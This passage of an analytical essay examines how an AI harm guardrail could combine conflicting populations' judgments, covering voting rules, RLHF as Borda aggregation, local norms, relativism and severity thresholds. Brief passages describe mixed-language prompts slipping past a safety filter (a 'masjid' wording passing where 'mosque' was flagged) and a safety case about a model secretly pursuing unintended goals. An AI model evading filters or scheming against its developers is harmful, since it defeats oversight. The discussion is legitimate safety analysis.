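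Steerable pluralism does fit a guardrail, since a model that faithfully applies the fourth population's standard will output "block" and one that applies the first population's will output "allow". But somebody has to tell the model which standard to apply, and it can be difficult to check that the model is applying it. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models follow the decision policies of particular organisations. In one domain, it found that models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how well their decision process matched the organisation's. Similarly, tests on cases like route B couldn't distinguish a guardrail that uses the mean from one that uses the median, because both allow the route.

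### Votes inside the training process

Most language models are already trained with a rule for combining people's judgments, though their developers rarely describe it as one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score answers from those comparisons, and the language model learns to produce answers with high scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that when people disagree, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible reward model, the scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting method. Here, an answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. This method favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Many developers first reduce each comparison to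 the majority's choice. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win.

If residents compared the two routes by likely harm, 90% would choose route A and 10% route B. Route A wins under both voting methods, although the mean favours route B. Route A would win by the same margin if the fourth population's figure were 0.13 instead of 0.60, because a comparison records which option people prefer but not how strongly.

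In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), a developer chooses explicitly whose judgments count by specifying a jury, for example six women and six men with equal numbers from four ethnic groups. A model predicts how each annotator in the training data would judge a new comment. The system then draws many juries that match the description and returns the verdict of the median jury. Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries to judge whether comments were toxic, and gave non-white jurors 2.9 times as much representation as a large existing dataset did. Their juries changed only 14% of the classifications, which suggests that the make-up of the jury matters mainly in contested cases.

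A jury returns one verdict, so it could serve as a guardrail, and it can give extra seats to the people an action affects. In one scenario from Gordon and colleagues, a news site reserves four of the twelve seats for the group an article concerns. If the cable jury reserved four seats for the fourth population, divided the rest in proportion to headcount and averaged the jurors' figures, the result would be about 0.21 and the guardrail would block route A. But if the jurors voted to allow or block, they would allow the trench by eight votes to four. Gordon and colleagues average numerical scores and use majority votes for yes-or-no classifications, so the reserved seats would protect the graves only if the jurors gave numerical scores.

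The jurors are also simulations. Taking the median of many juries protects the verdict against mistakes about a few individuals, but it doesn't help much if the model systematically misjudges a whole group, which seems most likely for groups with little data.

It also isn't obvious how to divide people into groups. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI was. Participants disagreed most about requests of middling to high harm, where it is likely to be hardest to decide what a guardrail should block. People who had experienced more online abuse gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. Race, income and the importance of religion didn't predict ratings by themselves, though they might matter in combination with other traits. Personalized models predicted the ratings better than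 models of a consensus. A jury balanced by ethnicity could therefore miss some of the divisions that matter.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should choose their combining rule deliberately, using social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. One of its proposals is to simulate a vote among a representative set of people each time the AI answers. This would work for a guardrail if the options were "allow" and "block".

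They also show that some rules reward exaggeration. Suppose one person would rate an answer 3 out of 10 and two others rate it 6. The first person can report 0 and pull the average down from 5 to 4, closer to the rating she wants. The median stays at 6 whatever she reports. If the cable guardrail uses the mean, the fourth population can get route B blocked by reporting 0.15 instead of 0.12, which raises the combined figure to 0.051. If it uses the median, exaggeration has no effect, but neither does an honest report of 0.60 for route A, because the median doesn't depend on how high a minority's figure is.

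### The price of a veto

A guardrail that uses the highest figure protects the graves under any set of weights, because it gives every population a veto. The cost rises quickly with the number of populations. Suppose that there are 195 of them, roughly one for each country, and that each independently objects to 2% of an AI's actions. The chance that at least one objects to a given action is

1 − 0.98^195 ≈ 0.98

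so the guardrail blocks about 98% of everything the AI tries to do, although every population would have accepted 98%. Ten populations would be enough to block 18% of actions, and 35 would block half.

This result depends on the assumption that populations object independently. If all 195 populations object to the same 2% of actions, the veto blocks only 2%. If they form ten independent blocs whose members always agree with each other, it blocks 18%. Objections probably also cluster by subject. Suppose nobody objects to 90% of actions, and each population independently objects to a fifth of the rest. Each still objects to 2% of all actions, but the veto now blocks almost all of the contested 10% and nothing else. The AI could still help with spreadsheets, but it would be nearly useless for questions about religion, sex or politics.

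Populations that object to entirely different things would block even more actions than populations whose objections are independent, and 50 of them would be enough to block every action. Jiang and colleagues' severity rankings suggest that views do overlap, so a global veto would probably block well under 98% of actions, but it could easily block several times 2%.

When people vote on questions of fact, shared views can make the majority less reliable. *Social Choice Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the Marquis de Condorcet's theorem that a majority is more reliable than its individual members if each is right more often than not and they judge independently. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about whether a digger will hit a water main, their majority has about a 98% chance of being right. If they all rely on the same old map, so they all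 give the same answer, the majority has only a 60% chance. The theorem is a good reason to combine forecasts from many places, but it doesn't help decide whether disturbing a grave is a harm, unless that question has a correct answer that people are more likely than not to find.

Even with only four populations, the veto blocks both routes, so the region gets no cable. Going without one may also harm people, perhaps patients who need a remote doctor, but the rule counts only the harms of acting. If every population could also object to doing nothing, the guardrail might reject every option, as with the contraception question.

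A defender of the veto can reply that small groups have good reasons to want one, since majorities have often built things on their land. This is a strong reason to protect them from severe harms, but it doesn't justify letting any one of 195 populations stop an action everywhere because it finds the action mildly distasteful.

### When a minority bears the harm

Averaging has the opposite fault, because the training-text weights give the fourth population only one-fiftieth of the total weight even though it is the only one with dead buried on the hillside. The damage could also accumulate, since a group that is outvoted because it is small will tend to be outvoted again for the same reason.

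The developer could respond by weighting populations according to how much an action affects them. If the fourth population had half the weight in decisions about the hillside, the mean for route A would be about 0.31. Weighting works well for graves, which have a location and identifiable descendants. It works less well for the joke about a prophet, because believers anywhere might say that the joke injures them, and whether it does is the original question.

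The standard could instead require broad consent before the guardrail allows an action. According to the encyclopedia's entry, such rules favour one option over the other, which can be reasonable when there is a presumption to protect, as when a jury presumes innocence. If populations with 95% of the weight had to find an action acceptable, the guardrail would block route A, which is acceptable to populations with only 90%. With the training-text weights, that share would be 98%, and route A would pass.

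A developer could also combine the mean with a limited veto. The guardrail would block an action if the mean exceeded 0.05 or if any population's figure exceeded 0.5. It would block route A under either set of weights and allow route B. If each of 195 populations' figures independently exceeded 0.5 for one action in 2,000, the veto would block about 9% of actions, or fewer if the populations' views overlapped. Of the rules considered here, this one seems to handle the two routes best, though somebody would also have to choose the second limit.

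### Is a grave worse than a water main?

All these calculations treat a 0.6 probability of harm as equally serious in every population, even though the harms differ. For the first population, H on the hillside might mean a labourer's broken arm, and for the fourth it means an ancestor's disturbed grave. If the developer counts a disturbed grave as half as serious as the other harms, the fourth population's figure is effectively 0.3, the mean for route A falls to 0.041, and the guardrail allows the trench. If the fourth population regards the damage as far worse than a broken arm, even 0.071 is much too low.

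Some economists have denied that such comparisons make sense. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that adding one person's utility to another's seems meaningless. The economist Amartya Sen replied that a planner judging which outcome is better for society may need to compare people's welfare, and can draw on information about what they are able to do and be. People make rough comparisons all the time. Hardly anyone doubts that losing a child is worse for one person than losing an umbrella is for another. Pairs like the grave and the water main are difficult because people have no common experience to compare.

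Using the median avoids part of this problem. The result depends only on which populations are above the limit, so changing the fourth population's figure from 0.6 to 0.3 makes no difference. But using the median still assumes that all four populations mean something similarly serious by "harm". If one of them applies the word to trivial annoyances, its judgment counts as much as another population's judgment about injuries.

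### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow is better known for his impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining individual rankings of more than two options into a collective ranking can satisfy five conditions at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists them. The method must accept every possible combination of individual rankings, and it must always produce a ranking without cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must too. No single person's preferences may always prevail. The collective order of any two options may depend only on how people rank those two. People sometimes cite the theorem as proof that no fair way of combining values exists, which is a broader claim than the one Arrow proved.

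Majority preferences can form a cycle, which shows why combining rankings is difficult. For example, a third route, C, might run through a marsh, and three equal groups might rank the routes ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of people would then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A, so each route would lose to another by a clear majority.

A guardrail that checks one action at a time doesn't have this problem, because it has only two options, to allow the action or block it. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only method for choosing between two options that gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters equally, treats both options equally, and ensures that a shift of votes toward an option never hurts it and always breaks a tie in its favour. A guardrail's designers may not want all of these properties. Weighting populations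 by training text treats people unequally, and a presumption in favour of blocking treats the options unequally.

Arrow's theorem applies when the system ranks several plans, or when developers merge national rankings of harms, such as those Jiang and colleagues collected, into one list. Even then, nobody has to accept a dictator. Conitzer and colleagues explain that the usual response is to drop the condition about pairs, which leaves many workable methods. They also show that the choice of method can change the result. In their example, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known voting methods each put a different option first.

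Dropping the ban on cycles is less promising. If collective strict preference must still be consistent but collective indifference need not be, the only methods left give each member of some group a veto. A guardrail that uses the highest figure is similar, since it gives every population a veto and resolves every disagreement by blocking.

The theorem also assumes that people supply only rankings, whereas the four populations supply figures. If an odd number of people grade the options on a common scale, ranking the options by their median grade can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, suitably reworded. According to the encyclopedia, if people may set very different thresholds for the same grade, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a closely related impossibility result applies. Numerical strengths of preference don't help either unless we can compare them between people.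 So the difficulty over the grave and the water main also determines whether Arrow's result applies to a system that has to rank the routes.

Conitzer and colleagues consider avoiding the collective decision. People who disagree about AI could have several systems, perhaps one for each country, just as friends who can't agree on a restaurant can split up. This might needlessly divide people, and systems with different goals might come into conflict. Separate systems would suit a chatbot that talks to one person at a time better than they would suit the cable, because whichever trench the agent digs affects all four populations.

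## What happens if each place's own norms apply?

When an action affects only one person or one community, a developer could have the guardrail follow local norms instead of combining populations.

### Why one standard might suit nobody

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), a team based mainly at Google DeepMind, make the most developed argument for applying local norms in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They start from the fact that people behave differently with friends, with family and at the office, usually without thinking about it. They call the sense that guides this behaviour *appropriateness*. Among strangers it consists of norms, which communities maintain through customary patterns of approval and disapproval. People can state explicit norms, such as laws and proverbs, as rules. They recognise implicit norms, such as how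 close to stand in conversation, but can't write them down as a single standard.

Appropriate behavior for AI systems also varies by setting. An assistant for comedy writers can swear, but one for kindergarten teachers shouldn't. Leibo and colleagues argue that a single standard for every setting would produce a "lowest common denominator" model that satisfies nobody, despite trying to please everybody. A chatbot often has no information about who is using it or why, so its developers make it bland enough for the least forgiving audience.

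They also doubt that anyone can write down a neutral shared core. They borrow the political philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between "thin" principles, which might hold across cultures, and the "thick" morality of a particular community. People react as strongly when someone breaks a purely local rule as when someone breaks a shared one, so they can't easily tell which of their rules other cultures share. Designers who try to list only thin principles may therefore include some of their own customs. This is a good reason to distrust introspection, but it's a weaker objection to a core based on comparative evidence, such as Curry and colleagues' survey of 60 societies.

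A second paper, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues' *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), rejects the assumption that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would converge on one set of values. It treats disagreement as permanent and considers how people can live together anyway. Courts, legislatures and habits of compromise already let people cooperate without agreeing. For AI, the paper recommends giving systems more information about their setting, letting communities customise the norms, updating those norms through feedback, and dividing authority among users, developers, platforms and regulators. The company that supplies the base model would still maintain "fundamental safety guardrails". The paper therefore supports a fixed layer beneath the local norms, but gives little detail about what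 that layer should contain.

### Harms that the usual categories miss

*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that standard safety categories leave out local concerns. The study used red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail. Students at universities in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and Mangalore and Phagwara in India attended workshops on AI safety, then wrote prompts for image generators and reported the results they considered harmful. They submitted 26,139 pairs of prompts and images, and for each pair they chose a type of harm from a list or selected "other" and explained the problem.

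Some of the explanations described violations of religious rules, such as a Sikh man smoking beside the Golden Temple. Others concerned manners or taboos. Participants in Ghana objected to a man waving with his left hand and to Ga fishermen fishing on a Tuesday, and one in Karnataka objected to a monitor lizard inside a house, which is a bad omen there. Rastogi and colleagues call the mismatch between such judgments and the usual safety categories "normative dissonance".

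This shows that the usual categories omit things some people care about, but it doesn't show how many people care about them. All the participants were students, and the researchers encouraged them to look for culturally specific failures. The analysis of written explanations also left out Nigeria, where participants wrote very few. Some of the reports concern depictions of wrongdoing rather than wrongdoing itself. For example, Indian law forbids keeping a peacock as a pet, but making a picture of a pet peacock doesn't harm the bird.

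Outsiders can also get local rules wrong. One participant objected to an image of someone chewing gum in Singapore because they thought it was illegal, but Singapore bans importing and selling most gum, not chewing it. A local standard should therefore rely on people who know the place and, for legal questions, probably on lawyers.

A guardrail with the right local rules can still miss a request that breaks them if the request is not entirely in English. Many of the students mixed English with local languages, and the researchers tested two safety filters on these prompts and on English translations. ShieldGemma, one of the filters, passed about 39% of the mixed-language prompts whose English translations it flagged. In one example, a filter flagged a request for an image of a man serving raw pork in a "mosque" but passed the same request with the word "masjid".

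### National rules and localised models

Some governments have written local standards for AI. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. They also prohibit promoting terrorism and ethnic hatred, and require providers to prevent discrimination and respect privacy.

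*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) makes these duties testable. This national standard took effect in November 2025 and lists 31 risks, of which eight concern socialist values, nine discrimination, five commercial violations, seven the rights of other people, and two the reliability of sensitive services such as medical information. It calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

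The list works much like an H, but the 90% requirement applies to a whole sample of answers, so a model can pass even if one answer in ten is unacceptable. The standard also limits excessive caution. Models may refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously seek illegal or unhealthy content, and developers must keep at least 500 test questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system, culture and history. According to an introductory note to the English translation of an earlier draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, some of the risks are recognised internationally, while others are specific to China's censored internet. Much of the Chinese list could therefore belong to a shared core, but not the rules about the socialist system.

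Companies are also adapting their models to particular countries. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum. It also sets limits on such changes. OpenAI says that in every deployment it will not let its models enable severe harms such as persecution, terrorism or mass surveillance. In its own consumer products, localisation may change the language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a law requires ChatGPT to omit something, ChatGPT will tell the user what type of information is missing and why.

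The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, says that localisation in consumer products should never override anything above the lowest level of rules, "except as it relates to legal compliance". So a national law could change what ChatGPT tells people in ways that a national custom could not. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that it didn't want to train models to judge instructions by its own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But when OpenAI defers to national law, it applies someone else's moral judgments, and it still decides which laws cross its red lines.

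A project in the United Arab Emirates could test these limits. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor, reported that OpenAI was working on a version of ChatGPT for the country's government. According to someone who worked on the project, the UAE hoped that this version would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Residents would still have the global ChatGPT, with restrictions where Emirati law required them. OpenAI's promises to keep facts balanced and omissions visible cover products it offers directly to consumers, so it's unclear whether they would protect people who use a government's own version.

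### Making H depend on location

A guardrail can follow local norms by using a separate harm event for each place. If H_ℓ is the event that counts as harm in place ℓ, and the system isn't sure which place is relevant, the probability of harm from an action *x* is

P(H | *x*) = Σ_ℓ P(ℓ | context) × P(H_ℓ | *x*, ℓ)

Suppose a shopkeeper asks an image generator for a poster of a man waving, and it draws him waving with his left hand. The poster has a 40% chance of breaking a custom the shop's customers care about if the shop is in Ghana, and a 1% chance if it is in Canada (these numbers are invented). If there is a 25% chance that the shop is in Ghana and a 75% chance that it is in Canada, the probability of harm is 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.01, or about 0.11. A guardrail with a limit of 0.20 would allow the poster. If the shopkeeper then mentions prices in cedis, Ghana's currency, the chance that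 the shop is in Ghana might rise to 95%. The probability of harm would then be about 0.38, and the guardrail would block the poster, though the system could draw the man waving with his right hand instead.

This average is a probability, unlike the share of labellers who object to the gift of a clock. The shop is in one country or the other, and more evidence can show which. But finding out where people are can be hard. In 2000, a Paris court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American site. Experts advising the court estimated that internet addresses would identify about 70% of French users, and that also asking people to declare their nationality would raise the figure to about 90%.

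Implicit norms are harder to put into H because nobody can state them precisely. The designer could instead use a predicted reaction, such as "most adults living there would disapprove". That gives H a definite answer, at least in principle, but it makes every unpopular action a harm, including some that injure no one.

### Which location?

Many actions involve several places. Suppose a lender in one country hires an AI agent to collect debts, and the agent runs on servers in a second country. It plans to shame a borrower in a third country into paying by telling her brother about her debt. The lender's country permits this, and people there consider it minor. A strict privacy law forbids it in the country with the servers. The borrower's country permits it, but most people there consider it a serious humiliation.

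The guardrail's limit is again 0.20, and the figures are invented:

| Whose norms apply | Probability of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The lender's country | 0.03 | Allow |
| The country with the servers | 0.95 | Block |
| The borrower's country, by law | 0.03 | Allow |
| The borrower's country, by custom | 0.70 | Block |
| The strictest of these | 0.95 | Block |

Applying the norms of the lender's country has some advantages. The developer knows where its customer is, and the lender has to answer to the courts there. But the borrower has no say in that country's laws, and a company could apply its own country's norms to people all over the world.

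The location of the servers is even easier to verify, but it has little to do with anyone's interests. A cloud company may move the computation overnight to where electricity is cheaper, and the same message to the same brother would then become acceptable.

The norms of the borrower's country seem the best default because she bears the harm and didn't choose the agent. European law on cross-border injuries similarly applies, as a general rule, the law of the country where the damage occurs, with exceptions such as when both parties live in the same country. This approach is harder to apply when an action affects people in many places. A public web page has readers everywhere, so protecting each reader by her own country's norms would let the strictest country control what everyone else can read.

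Blocking whatever any of the three countries forbids would be cautious, but it would recreate the veto on a smaller scale. American courts often apply the law of the place with the most significant relationship to the dispute. This test is flexible, but a guardrail would have to predict its result before estimating harm.

Governments apply their own rules to AI whatever standard developers choose. The Chinese central government applies its rules to AI services offered to the public in mainland China, and authorises technical measures against foreign services that break them. The EU's AI Act covers some foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. Several countries can therefore claim authority over the same action, and a company may have to obey more than one of them. This overlap is more serious for harms large enough to cross many borders at once.

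Local norms can also belong to a group rather than a territory. In India, Hindus, Muslims and Christians have different family laws, so the rules on divorce or inheritance may depend on a person's religion. The communities that Leibo and colleagues discuss can be as small as an online forum, and one person may belong to a dozen of them. A local standard therefore needs at least one non-local rule for choosing whose norms apply.

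### Law, custom and private opinion

In the debt example, the law and the custom of the same country led to different answers. Laws are easier to find than customs, and courts can usually interpret them, but they also allow many things that most people consider cruel and forbid some that hardly anyone minds. An agent whose guardrail followed only the law could humiliate the borrower, while an agent whose guardrail followed only custom might help people break laws that protect others.

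Custom can also differ from what residents privately think. In a 2020 study, the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that most of the young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia supported women's right to work outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. Correcting this mistake made the men more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. A guardrail based on what people say in public, or on what they expect their neighbours to say, could have enforced a norm that most of those men didn't support.

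Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a sense of what is appropriate can suppress political discussion that would reveal how unpopular an authoritarian government is. A language model learns partly from published text, which in such a country contains what people were willing or allowed to say. LawZero's method of recording statements as communication acts would help, because the system needn't treat public praise for a government as evidence that the speaker means it. But to estimate private opinion, the system would need other evidence, such as anonymous surveys, which the government may forbid.

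### People whom local norms harm

Local norms can also cause harm. In 1955, law and custom in Montgomery, Alabama, required Rosa Parks to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Leibo and colleagues cite Parks as an example of someone who deliberately breaks a norm to weaken it. An AI that followed Montgomery's official norms would have advised her to give up her seat, and might have refused to help organise the bus boycott that followed. Montgomery's many Black residents were as local as the people who wrote the rules, but the state kept most of them from voting.

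The proposal to keep updating norms through feedback only partly deals with this. An AI that learns from approval and disapproval will change its advice after the community changes, and until then it will discourage the people trying to change the community's norms. If most residents rely on such systems, that could slow the change.

Persecution is an even harder case, because a local standard can treat the victim as the source of the harm. More than 60 countries criminalise sex between men. Suppose H in one of them is "someone breaks the law". An agent that searches private messages for the police and lists suspected gay men might break no law, in which case the guardrail would allow it. A man who asks how to meet a partner without the police finding out would be planning a crime, so the guardrail would block his request.

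OpenAI's red lines against persecution and mass surveillance should rule out the police agent everywhere, but they do less for the man asking for help. Albergotti describes a possible future case in which a user asks ChatGPT about gay rights and gets a message that the request violates local law. This is better than a false answer because the user knows something is missing and can look elsewhere, but he still doesn't get the information. National rules may also require more than silence. China's measures require providers that discover illegal use to keep records and report it to the authorities. LawZero's assumption that silence is the cautious option fails if the provider reports the refused request to the police.

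Giving a minority its own standards helps some of its members but can leave others exposed to harm from within the group. In 1985, India's Supreme Court ruled that Shah Bano, an elderly Muslim woman whose husband had divorced her, was entitled to maintenance under a law that applied to all religions. After protests from Muslim organisations, Parliament passed a law in 1986 that restricted such claims. Supporters saw this as protecting a minority's family law from the majority, but many Muslim women opposed it. In a case like this, developers who wanted an AI guardrail to defer to the community would have to decide whether its religious leaders or these women represented it.

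Minorities can also object to each other's conduct. Participants in *Going PLACES* reported an image of a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque in Hyderabad. Christians and Muslims are both minorities in India, so a rule that blocks whatever offends a minority could protect one group from offence by restricting the other's worship. Local law on public assembly might settle where the choir may sing, but the two groups could still disagree about whether the singing harms anyone.

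Leibo and colleagues suggest that people who dislike an AI's norms could choose one that suits them better. This helps a user who wants a ruder comedy assistant, but not the borrower, who never chose the lender's agent, or a child whose parents choose the AI for her.

### Choosing the laxest place

If users or companies can choose the location, they can also choose the rules. A user can hide where he is with a virtual private network, and a company can register abroad. One permissive country is then enough to create a loophole, which is the reverse of the global veto, under which a single country could stop almost anything. If each of 195 countries independently forbade 98% of actions, there would be about a 98% chance, by the same arithmetic, that at least one permitted any given action. Countries don't make laws independently, so the real chance would be lower.

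Applying the norms of the affected person's location makes it harder to avoid strict norms by moving, since a lender can move its office but can't easily move the borrower. It doesn't help when users mainly affect themselves, or when they can lie about who the victim is. A developer could trust a user's claimed location only when the stakes are low. A false location does much less harm if it gets the user a poster of someone raising the wrong hand than if it gets the user help with stalking.

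The same ways of evading local norms also protect some people from bad ones. Albergotti expects that users in countries with strict censorship may turn to open models run on their own devices, and that dissidents may distribute models that question their rulers. A guardrail that stops people from evading local rules would stop this too. Developers therefore can't decide how much evasion to tolerate without judging which local rules deserve enforcement, and a local standard was supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

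### Does relativism support tolerance?

Some people favour local norms because they think no society has the authority to judge another. Philosophers call one version of this view normative relativism, the claim that we ought not to interfere with people who are following their own society's moral standards. It differs from metaethical relativism, which is a view about what makes moral claims true.

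People often argue from the metaethical view to the normative one. They reason that if no moral standard is correct for everybody, we have no right to impose ours and should tolerate the practices of other societies. For AI, this would mean that a company in California should not enforce Californian ideas of harm in Cairo.

The philosopher Bernard Williams and others objected that "everyone should tolerate other societies" is itself a universal moral rule, since it applies even to societies that reject tolerance. This contradicts the premise that no moral rule applies to everyone. A relativist can avoid the contradiction by saying that tolerance is right only by her own society's standards. But then she has no argument against a developer whose society believes in spreading its values by force, because imposing them would be right by that society's standards.

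Two of the best-known defenders of relativism make more careful arguments. Gilbert Harman held that morality rests on implicit agreements, which people reach by something like bargaining. On his account, it makes little sense to tell someone outside the agreement that she morally ought to follow it. This gives people from different societies a reason to negotiate when neither side can show that the other has made a mistake, but it doesn't require them to refrain from interfering with each other. Harman thought we could still call an outsider such as Hitler evil, and his theory allows us to fight such a person.

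David Wong accepts that relativism alone doesn't imply tolerance, so he adds a premise. In *Moral Relativity* (1984), he proposed that we shouldn't interfere with other people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were fully rational and informed. If relativism is true, some disagreements would remain however well people reasoned, so we couldn't always justify interfering, and in those cases we would have a reason to leave people alone. This argument avoids the contradiction because the reason for tolerance comes from the added principle. Wong allows other moral considerations to outweigh this principle, and in later work he argued that human nature and the need for cooperation limit which moralities are adequate.

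Wong's principle protects people from interference that others couldn't justify to them. Its implications for a harm standard depend largely on whether it applies within a society or only between societies. The police who hunt gay men couldn't justify that interference to the men in terms the men would have to accept. So if the principle also protects individuals within a society, it gives a company a reason to refuse the police, and the result looks more like a list of individual rights than deference to local norms. An advocate of local standards could apply the principle only between societies, but would need to explain why a government deserves more tolerance than the people it governs.

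### Respecting custom without relativism

Someone who believes in universal moral truths can still have good reasons to follow local customs, because one rule can require different conduct in different places, as with the clock in Taipei. A universal rule against killing people requires motorists to drive on the left in Britain and on the right in France. Similarly, a rule against needless offence requires the image generator to change which hand the man waves with in Ghana.

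Self-government is another reason to defer to local norms, since residents who have voted for a rule have a claim to live under it even if outsiders think it unwise. A universalist may also defer because residents understand their circumstances better, which is part of the case for the margin of appreciation, or because she might be wrong about the moral question.

These reasons have different limits, which is useful to a designer. The reason based on offence no longer applies when nobody affected minds. Self-government gives much less support to a rule imposed by a monarch, or passed by a majority that excluded a minority from the vote. Local knowledge matters more for judging whether a custom will cause distress than for judging whether torture is wrong. The relativist's argument has no such limit unless she adds another principle, as Wong did.

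Leibo and colleagues (2025) deny that they are relativists and describe their view as "pragmatism in the face of value pluralism". They respect local norms mainly to prevent disagreements from becoming destabilising conflict. They note that societies condemn some extreme acts, such as war crimes, but they treat these condemnations as practical protections for coexistence rather than timeless truths. This concern for coexistence gives them a reason to oppose a community that attacks its neighbours, or a company whose AI provokes unrest by ignoring local values.

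Appealing to stability gives Leibo and colleagues less to say about an oppressive society that is at peace. A caste system can last for centuries without seriously threatening public order, particularly if the people at the bottom cannot resist. They reply in part that flourishing also depends on keeping the losers of collective decisions engaged in society, and they recognise that people once considered slavery appropriate. But if the company's fixed layer is supposed to protect those at the bottom even when their oppression is stable, it needs a justification other than stability, such as their individual rights.

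## Do catastrophic harms need a different answer from everyday ones?

A developer who only wants to prevent catastrophes might think she can include mass death in H and let others settle most of these disagreements about etiquette. People disagree about whether clocks, jokes and left-handed waves are harmful, but nearly everyone counts the death of a million people as harm.

She is largely right about an event like that, and the choice of standard hardly matters. Suppose the four populations on the cable's route all regard a plague as a harm and accept the same forecast of its probability. Their four figures are identical, so the mean, the median and the highest all equal that figure, whatever weight each population has. But some catastrophes kill nobody, and a guardrail has to set a limit on an event's probability as well as name the event.

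### Large harms and coordinated errors

LawZero's safety case seems well suited to this developer, because it deals with harms that take many coordinated misjudgments. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, the limit for the whole deployment. They prove, under stated assumptions, that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most

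C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones that do equally well on the training objective. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply that by at most 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. Nobody can compute R or C directly, but Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because so many errors would have to occur together, and C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

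So the argument depends on how many misjudgments a harm requires, not on how bad the harm is. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives a counterexample. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. If a guardrail let an AI agent release an update like that because of a single honest mistake, LawZero's theorem would offer no assurance, despite the size of the damage.

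Conversely, a harm that requires thousands of coordinated errors can still be controversial. A chatbot that gradually persuaded a million young people to leave their parents' religion would have to get past the guardrail repeatedly, so the theorem might well apply. But many of the parents would disagree with their children about whether the result was a catastrophe or freedom.

Bengio and colleagues also leave out people who deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm. They measure safety against what the data support, so the guardrail can miss a hazard that the data don't reveal, and the theorem would still hold. A developer worried about bioterrorism or an unknown pathogen would need other protection as well.

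### Who decides what is severe?

Google DeepMind has described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". For cases in the middle range, below the destruction of humanity, it says that deciding whether a harm is severe is "the purview of society", not the company.

This is a reasonable position for a company, but society hasn't provided an answer. The external reviewers ran into this problem when they examined DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. In it, DeepMind argues that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, but doesn't define severe harm. The reviewers replied that without a consensus the company must at least state what scale of harm it means, because nobody can check a claim about an undefined property. They adopted their own cut-off for a single incident, which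 was losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

The CrowdStrike failure passes this test. Knight Capital's faulty code deployment in 2012 doesn't, although the trading firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. That seems a sensible place for the threshold if the victims are large Western companies. But Tonga's yearly output is only about half a billion dollars, so an incident that wiped out all of it would fall below the financial threshold. A fixed sum looks universal, but the same loss can be minor in one country and ruinous in another. A designer could use a share of national income instead, but then a much smaller loss would count as severe in Tonga than in the United States, and some people would object.

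### Surveillance, domination and gambles

A cut-off in deaths and dollars also misses harms to freedom, such as mass surveillance, which needn't kill anyone or cost a billion dollars. In 2021, UNESCO's member states, including China, adopted a recommendation that rules out using AI for mass surveillance. The same year, the European Court of Human Rights held in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* that governments may intercept communications in bulk if they have adequate safeguards, which Britain's system lacked. A government that scans millions of messages can accept both the recommendation and the ruling by maintaining that its programme isn't mass surveillance.

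Suppose a city asks an AI agent to link its cameras to a face-recognition system. If the harm is defined as the authorities being able to track most residents without a warrant, the network itself is the harm, and the guardrail blocks it. If the harm is defined as the authorities using tracking to punish lawful dissent, the guardrail may allow the network in a city with a decent government, and a worse government may later inherit it. Residents who fear crime and residents who fear the police could reasonably choose different definitions.

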